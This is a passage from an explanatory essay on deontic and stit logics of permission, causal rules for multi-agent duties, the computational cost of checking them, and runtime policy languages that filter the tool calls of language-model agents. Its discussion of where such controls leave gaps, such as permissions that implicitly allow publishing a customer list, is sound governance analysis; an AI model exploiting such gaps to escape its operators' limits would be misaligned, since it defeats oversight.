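The two readings of the city's regulation are strong permissions. To illustrate the weak ones, Shi replaces the regulation with a contract that the factory can satisfy only by discharging at least 30 grams a day. The factory has a weak permission to ensure that the fish survive, because the contract permits 35 grams and that amount ensures their survival. It doesn't have the strong permission, because the contract rules out 20 grams, which would also ensure their survival. If the minimum is 50 grams, no permitted amount ensures that the fish survive, since the other factory may add 60. But 50 grams still admits of their survival, so the factory keeps the weak permission to admit of it.

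Weak permissions are useful for checking whether two sets of rules are compatible. If the strict regulation applies alongside the 30-gram contract, the factory can satisfy both by discharging between 30 and 40 grams. No amount satisfies both the regulation and the 50-gram contract. An operator faces the same question when a security team and a product team each give an agent a list of allowed commands.

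We can also write the four permissions in XSTIT, the stit operator with a one-step delay. Let *d* mean that A's present action is permitted, □ mean "on every history through this moment", and ◇ mean "on at least one history through this moment".

| Permission | Translation |
|---|---|
| WE(A, φ) | ◇(*d* ∧ XSTIT φ) |
| WA(A, φ) | ◇(*d* ∧ ¬XSTIT ¬φ) |
| SE(A, φ) | □(XSTIT φ → *d*) |
| SA(A, φ) | □(¬XSTIT ¬φ → *d*) |

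Shi doesn't call this an exact reduction, because stit evaluates a formula at a moment and a history, whereas his logic evaluates it at a state. The difference matters little here because each translation begins with □ or ◇, so it has the same truth value on every history through a given moment.

The four can't be reduced to fewer by defining one verb in terms of the other. That works without permissions, because an action ensures φ exactly when it doesn't admit of not-φ. With permissions, however, the negation of "some permitted action ensures φ" is "every permitted action admits of not-φ", which is not one of the four.

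Shi proves that none of the four permissions can be defined through the other three if there are at least two agents, or one agent and chance. His proof for WA uses a system with three states, *s*, *t* and *u*, in which every action is permitted and a statement *p* is true only in *u*. He shows that any formula without WA is true in all three states, in none, only in *u*, or only in *s* and *t*. Such a formula therefore always has the same truth value in *s* as in *t*, whereas WA(A, *p*) differs between them because A has an action that may lead to *u* in *s* but none in *t*. A policy language meant to express all four permissions therefore needs a separate construct for each.

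### Two old paradoxes

The terms "weak" and "strong" come from an older debate about permitting states of affairs. Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger added a constant meaning "all normative demands are met" to deontic logic. A state is weakly permitted if it can occur while all demands are met. Johan van Benthem's strong permission, from 1979, requires that all demands are met *whenever* the state occurs.

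Weak permission leads to Ross's paradox. If a child may eat an apple, it follows that the child may eat an apple or drink alcohol, because "the child eats an apple or drinks alcohol" is true whenever the child eats an apple. This is harmless if "may" only means that some permitted action makes the statement true, but dangerous if an agent reads it as permission to choose either option.

People usually take "you may have an apple or a banana" to permit either fruit, but weak permission guarantees only that at least one is allowed. This is the paradox of free choice permission. Strong permission avoids it, since permitting every action that admits of "apple or banana" permits every action that admits of either.

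Strong permission has a worse problem for operators, because permission for a statement implies permission for any more specific statement. Suppose A may take any action that admits of the backup's survival. Every action that admits of "the backup survives and the customer list becomes public" also admits of "the backup survives", so A may take it. An operator who tells an agent that it may do anything as long as the backup survives has also permitted it to publish the customer list. To avoid this, the operator must put every condition that matters into φ or state separate prohibitions that override the permission.

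### Strong permission forbids nothing

Shi takes the strict reading of the regulation to mean that the factory should not discharge more than 40 grams. But the formula for strong permission to ensure requires only that every safe amount is permitted, so it would still be true if the city also permitted 500 grams.

In the backup example, all four permissions can be true while A is free to delete the file. The table gives their truth values for different sets of permitted actions, where φ means "the backup survives".

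| A's permitted actions | WE | WA | SE | SA | Every permitted action ensures survival | No permitted action ensures loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete, leave, lock | true | true | true | true | false | false |
| leave, lock | true | true | true | true | false | true |
| lock | true | true | true | false | true | true |
| leave | false | true | false | false | false | true |

The first two rows agree on all four permissions, although A may delete the backup in one and not in the other. A specification needs a limit as well, which is a separate formula. "Every permitted action ensures φ" means that no permitted action admits of not-φ, or ¬WA(A, ¬φ). The lenient limit, that no permitted action ensures not-φ, is ¬WE(A, ¬φ). The complete strict rule for the factory is therefore

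SE(A, φ) ∧ ¬WA(A, ¬φ)

which makes the permitted actions exactly those that ensure φ. The complete lenient rule is SA(A, φ) ∧ ¬WE(A, ¬φ), which makes them exactly those that admit of φ.

A strong permission can also be true because there is no action to permit. One of Shi's inference rules implies that if A has a permitted action that ensures the backup's survival, then B has a strong permission to ensure its loss. Because A can keep the backup safe, B has no action that ensures its loss, so "every such action is permitted" holds trivially. Translated into English for an agent's instructions, this permission would sound like a licence for sabotage, so anyone translating such formulas should check that the actions exist.

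### Four rules for the backup

The tests in the earlier sections can now become rules that A and B follow in advance. A causal test applies to a completed history, so a causal rule has to consider whether an action *could turn out* to be a cause in at least one profile that contains it. Take four rules:

- The **lenient rule** forbids any action that ensures the loss.
- The **strict rule** forbids any action that admits of the loss.
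- The **causal rule** forbids any action that could turn out to be a cause, or part of a cause, of the loss under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.
- The **causal rule without omissions** is the same, except that doing nothing never counts as a cause.

| Rule | A may | B may | Backup safe if both obey? | Safe if A obeys, whatever B does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | leave, lock | delete, leave | no | no |
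| Strict | lock | nothing | B cannot obey | yes |
| Causal | lock | leave | yes | yes |
| Causal without omissions | leave, lock | leave | yes | no |

Under the lenient rule, A must not delete the backup, but B may, because B's command doesn't ensure the loss as long as A can still lock the file. If A leaves the file alone and B deletes it, the backup is gone and both agents have obeyed the rule. The rule protects the backup only from an agent that can destroy it without anyone else's cooperation.

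Under the strict rule, A must lock the file, since deleting it or leaving it alone could each lead to the loss. But B has no permitted action, because A might delete the backup even if B does nothing. The strict reading also leaves the small factory in the river example with no permitted action. The large factory could discharge more than 100 grams by itself, so the small factory cannot ensure that the fish survive even if it discharges nothing.

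A rule that B cannot obey conflicts with the principle that "ought" implies "can", on some readings of it. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) formalises ten versions of the principle. One of the weaker versions requires only that the obligatory result is possible. B's duty passes this test because the backup can survive, but it fails the version implied by Horty's theory, which requires the agent to have a choice that guarantees the result. A stronger version, called *control*, also requires that the agent could have guaranteed a violation. A's duty to protect the backup passes this test as long as A can delete the file. If the operator removed that ability and left A only the lock, A would no longer have the duty. That seems wrong for a guard, and van Berkel and Lyon also suggest that this version may be too strong.

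The operator can repair the strict rule by assuming that A obeys its own limit when working out B's. If A always locks the file, B can do anything without putting the backup at risk. Similarly, if the large factory keeps to 40 grams, the small one can discharge its full 60.

More generally, the operator can choose the two agents' permissions together so that every combination of permitted actions keeps the backup. There are two ways to do this without forbidding more than necessary. Either A must lock the file and B may take any action, or B must leave the file alone and A may leave it or lock it. The choice determines which agent has to keep the file safe.

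The causal rule imposes both burdens. A must lock the file, because leaving it alone would be a cause of the loss if B deleted it. B must not delete the file, because its command would be a cause of the loss if A left the file alone. In the river example, the rule allows the large factory 40 grams and the small one nothing, because any amount from the small factory could make the difference on a day when the large one discharged 100 grams. The two factories together may therefore discharge only 40 grams, although the river can take 100.

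One advantage of the causal rule over verdicts reached after the fact is that B's permission doesn't depend on whether the model has separate variables for A's deleting and locking. When both agents delete the file, the Halpern–Pearl definition counts B's command as part of a cause only if the model has those separate variables. But in the profile where A leaves the file and B deletes it, B's command is a cause in either model, so the rule always forbids that command. B therefore breaks its rule when both agents delete the file, even if the definition doesn't count its command as a cause of that loss.

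If omissions don't count as causes, B's permissions stay the same, but A may leave the file unlocked. Whether A has a duty to protect the backup therefore depends on whether doing nothing can be a cause. In the river example, the two causal rules give the same limits because neither factory can take a protective action like locking a file, so discharging nothing is always its safest option.

Requiring A to lock the file protects the backup even if B breaks its rule. Otherwise, B could destroy the backup while A complies fully. But the causal rule imposes this duty on too many agents. If twenty other agents could also lock the file, each one's failure would be a cause in the profile where all of them fail and B deletes the file. They would all have to lock it every time, although one lock is enough. An operator who wants only one agent to have the duty has to name that agent, or use a ranking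 of what is normal to exclude the others' omissions as causes.

Counting omissions can also leave an agent with no permitted action. When two agents each have to save a file to one of two slots without communicating, either choice could be a cause of a collision, so the causal rule forbids both. If the agents can also do nothing, a rule that never counts omissions as causes always permits that, but an agent that does nothing fails to save its file.

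Shi notes that his factory example is a variant of one of Halpern's and that there is still no formal investigation of how norms, causation and responsibility interact. The lenient and strict rules rest on a logic with a complete set of axioms. The two causal rules combine parts of separate theories, and anyone who adopts them has to check their consequences case by case.

### What it costs to check a rule

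*Model checking* determines whether a rule is true in a given system, such as the backup table. *Satisfiability checking* determines whether any system could make a set of rules true together, which can reveal contradictions before anyone builds the system.

Model checking Shi's permissions takes little computation. To check whether A has a weak permission to ensure φ, the algorithm starts with all of A's actions, goes through the possible transitions one by one, and crosses out any action that leads to a state where φ is false. The remaining actions ensure φ, and the permission holds if at least one of them is permitted. The strong permission to ensure φ requires all of them to be permitted. The running time is proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the system, which is the number of states, transitions and available actions.

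That is fast only relative to the size of the table. The backup example has six profiles, but a system of twenty agents with three actions each has about 3.5 billion profiles in every state. An operator with many agents has to either group them or describe the system more compactly and give up the simple algorithm.

Causal tests are harder. To show that a single variable is a cause under the modified definition, one has to find a set of other variables to hold fixed and an alternative value for the candidate. Checking a proposed set is quick, but the number of possible sets doubles with every variable and exceeds 10¹⁵ at fifty variables. Halpern proves that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If the candidate consists of several variables, the problem is DP-complete, because one has to show both that a suitable set exists and that no smaller cause does.

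Checking a cause is generally harder under the older definitions. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) shows that it is complete for D₂ᵖ, a class one level higher, under the 2005 version. Under the 2001 version, it is NP-complete if every variable has two values, but otherwise it also moves up a level.

These are worst cases, and some common systems avoid them. A *fault tree* is an engineering diagram of how component failures combine to bring down a system. For instance, a customer's data may be lost if the main disk and the backup disk both fail. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that checking causes in such trees takes polynomial time under the modified definition but remains NP-complete under the two older ones. A rule about harm to somebody, and not just about a loss, need not be harder to check than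 one about causes. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) shows that deciding whether an event harmed an agent, on a definition built on actual cause, is also DP-complete.

Working out a causal permission takes more computation than reaching a single verdict, because one has to repeat the test for every profile in which the action could occur. An auditor investigating one incident needs the equations and a record of each variable's value. Someone writing a permission needs no record, but has to consider every record that could arise. Applying the lenient or strict rule requires only the table of options and outcomes.

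Satisfiability in stit is harder still. For one agent, it is as hard as for S5, one of the simplest logics of necessity. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* shows that it is NEXPTIME-complete for two or more agents, so the time needed can grow at least exponentially with the length of the rules. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) suggests why. Any satisfiable formula of length *m* has a model in which each agent has at most 2ᵐ actions. A search can therefore stop at that size, but for a formula of length 30 the limit is about a billion actions per agent.

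Andreas Herzig and François Schwarzentruber proved in 2008 that if rules may also refer to what groups see to, no algorithm can answer the question in every case with three or more agents. Someone who writes rules about arbitrary groups therefore cannot count on software to detect every contradiction. Rules about individuals are safer in this respect. According to van Berkel, Yuko Murakami proved in 2005 that Horty's theory of what an individual ought to do is decidable.

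| Question | What one needs | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Does a permission hold in this system? (Shi) | table of options and outcomes, permitted actions | linear time |
| Was this variable a cause? (modified Halpern–Pearl) | equations, record of values | NP-complete |
| Were these variables together a cause? (modified Halpern–Pearl) | equations, record of values | DP-complete |
| Are these rules about individuals consistent? (stit, two or more agents) | the rules | NEXPTIME-complete |
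| Are these rules about groups consistent? (stit, three or more agents) | the rules | undecidable |

The undecidability result applies to questions about every possible system at once, so it matters less to an operator who already has a model. In a finite table, the operator can easily work out what a group of agents guarantees by looking at the outcomes that their joint choice leaves open.

### What policy languages for AI agents can express

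Developers have published many languages for controlling language-model agents since 2025. Most work as filters. The agent proposes a tool call, and a program outside the language model allows or blocks it. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shared premise of the industry, since a model's own reasoning is too variable to enforce a policy.

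The simplest rules concern one call at a time. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a triggering event, conditions and an enforcement step. For example, if an agent starts a financial transaction above some amount, the system asks the user to confirm it. *AgentCap* (2026) has five kinds of policy block, which grant capabilities, forbid an agent from holding certain capabilities together, limit delegation, revoke capabilities when trust falls, and describe legitimate workflows. Its analyser also finds capabilities that nobody can obtain because the constraints contradict each other. This is a practical check similar to the one that would have caught B's impossible rule.

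Other rules depend on what happened earlier. Shi leaves permissions over several steps to future work, giving the example of a child who may eat one ice cream a day. If the child eats one in the morning, another isn't permitted that afternoon. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar rule for agents, which forbids an action if the agent read a finance document earlier in the session. It lists such rules among the requirements that existing policy languages don't meet unless they are extended.

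*Sapien* (2026) is built for this purpose. A policy is a pattern of allowed sequences of tool calls, and the engine allows a new call only if the resulting sequence could still be the start of an allowed one. An operator could use this to allow a deletion only after the agent has made a second copy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which follows chains of dependence between events, including chains that cross between agents. Of these languages, FORGE comes closest to providing the record that a causal test needs, although depending on an event is not the same as being caused by it.

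None of these filters works out whether a command ensures a loss or only leaves one possible. The operator has to do that beforehand, using a model of what the other agents can do, and then list the allowed commands. A filter that denies anything not on the list supplies the limit that strong permission lacks. Joshi and colleagues' basic policy works this way.

A duty to maintain something is much harder to express. AgentCap's five blocks include no obligations. In Sapien, an agent that stops making calls has still produced the beginning of an allowed sequence, so the engine has nothing to block. Likewise, any filter that only reacts to proposed calls can stop A from deleting the backup but cannot make A lock it, so it can enforce the causal rule without omissions but not the full causal rule.

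Temporal logic is the dominant specification language in research on verifying language-model agents, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). The formula AG φ means that φ is true at every point on every possible path, so AG "the backup exists" describes exactly what the customer wants. But the formula doesn't mention an agent. If it fails because A left the file unlocked and B deleted it, the formula doesn't determine which of them had a duty. It is an agentless norm, like "the backup must survive", so the operator still has to derive a rule for each agent from it.

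Some languages do have obligations. AOPL, which Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo designed in 2008, has separate predicates for what an agent may do, what it must do and which rules it should prefer. It applies them to a diagram of states and actions much like Shi's model. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) notes that AOPL doesn't clearly relate permissions to obligations, so the two can conflict, as when an agent must do something it has no permission to do.

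*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) studies assistants in cars and comes closer to a condition on the state of the world. One policy requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. If the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the system generates obligations to close the first two, the driver's and the front passenger's. These obligations arise when the assistant uses the air-conditioning tool, so if a passenger opens a window ten minutes later, the policy as written doesn't require the assistant to close it. In von Wright's terms, the assistant has to produce a state but not preserve it.

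In that system, a language model also translates the written policy into rules at the start of a conversation. The exact meaning of a phrase such as "as long as" would therefore depend on the model's translation, unless someone checks it.

Of these works, Joshi and colleagues' has the most developed treatment of obligations. They criticise the widely used policy languages XACML, Rego and Cedar for covering only what is permitted and prohibited. In their system, AgenticRei, a permission can carry a duty. For example, an agent may install software on a company's machine but must then notify the chief information security officer. The system records the duty with a deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline. A *dispensation* can release an agent from a duty. In their banking example, a payments agent must file a report on certain transactions within 15 days, unless the other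 party is legally exempt.

All of their examples attach a duty to something the agent has just done, and none gives it a standing duty to keep a condition true. An operator could probably build one for the nightly backup by attaching to each renewal a duty to renew again within 24 hours. Meeting each duty would create the next, and the first missed night would raise an alarm. The operator would have to create the first duty when handing A the job and add a separate rule to end the chain when someone else took over.

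This would only approximate a duty to maintain the backup, because it requires A to perform an action, not to achieve a result. If B deleted the file an hour after A renewed it, A would have met its duty and would not have to act again until the next night. The system also can't make A act. As Joshi and colleagues point out, their software can reliably issue an obligation, but it can only monitor whether the agent carries it out. If the backup must never lapse, the operator needs something else to renew it when the alarm sounds.
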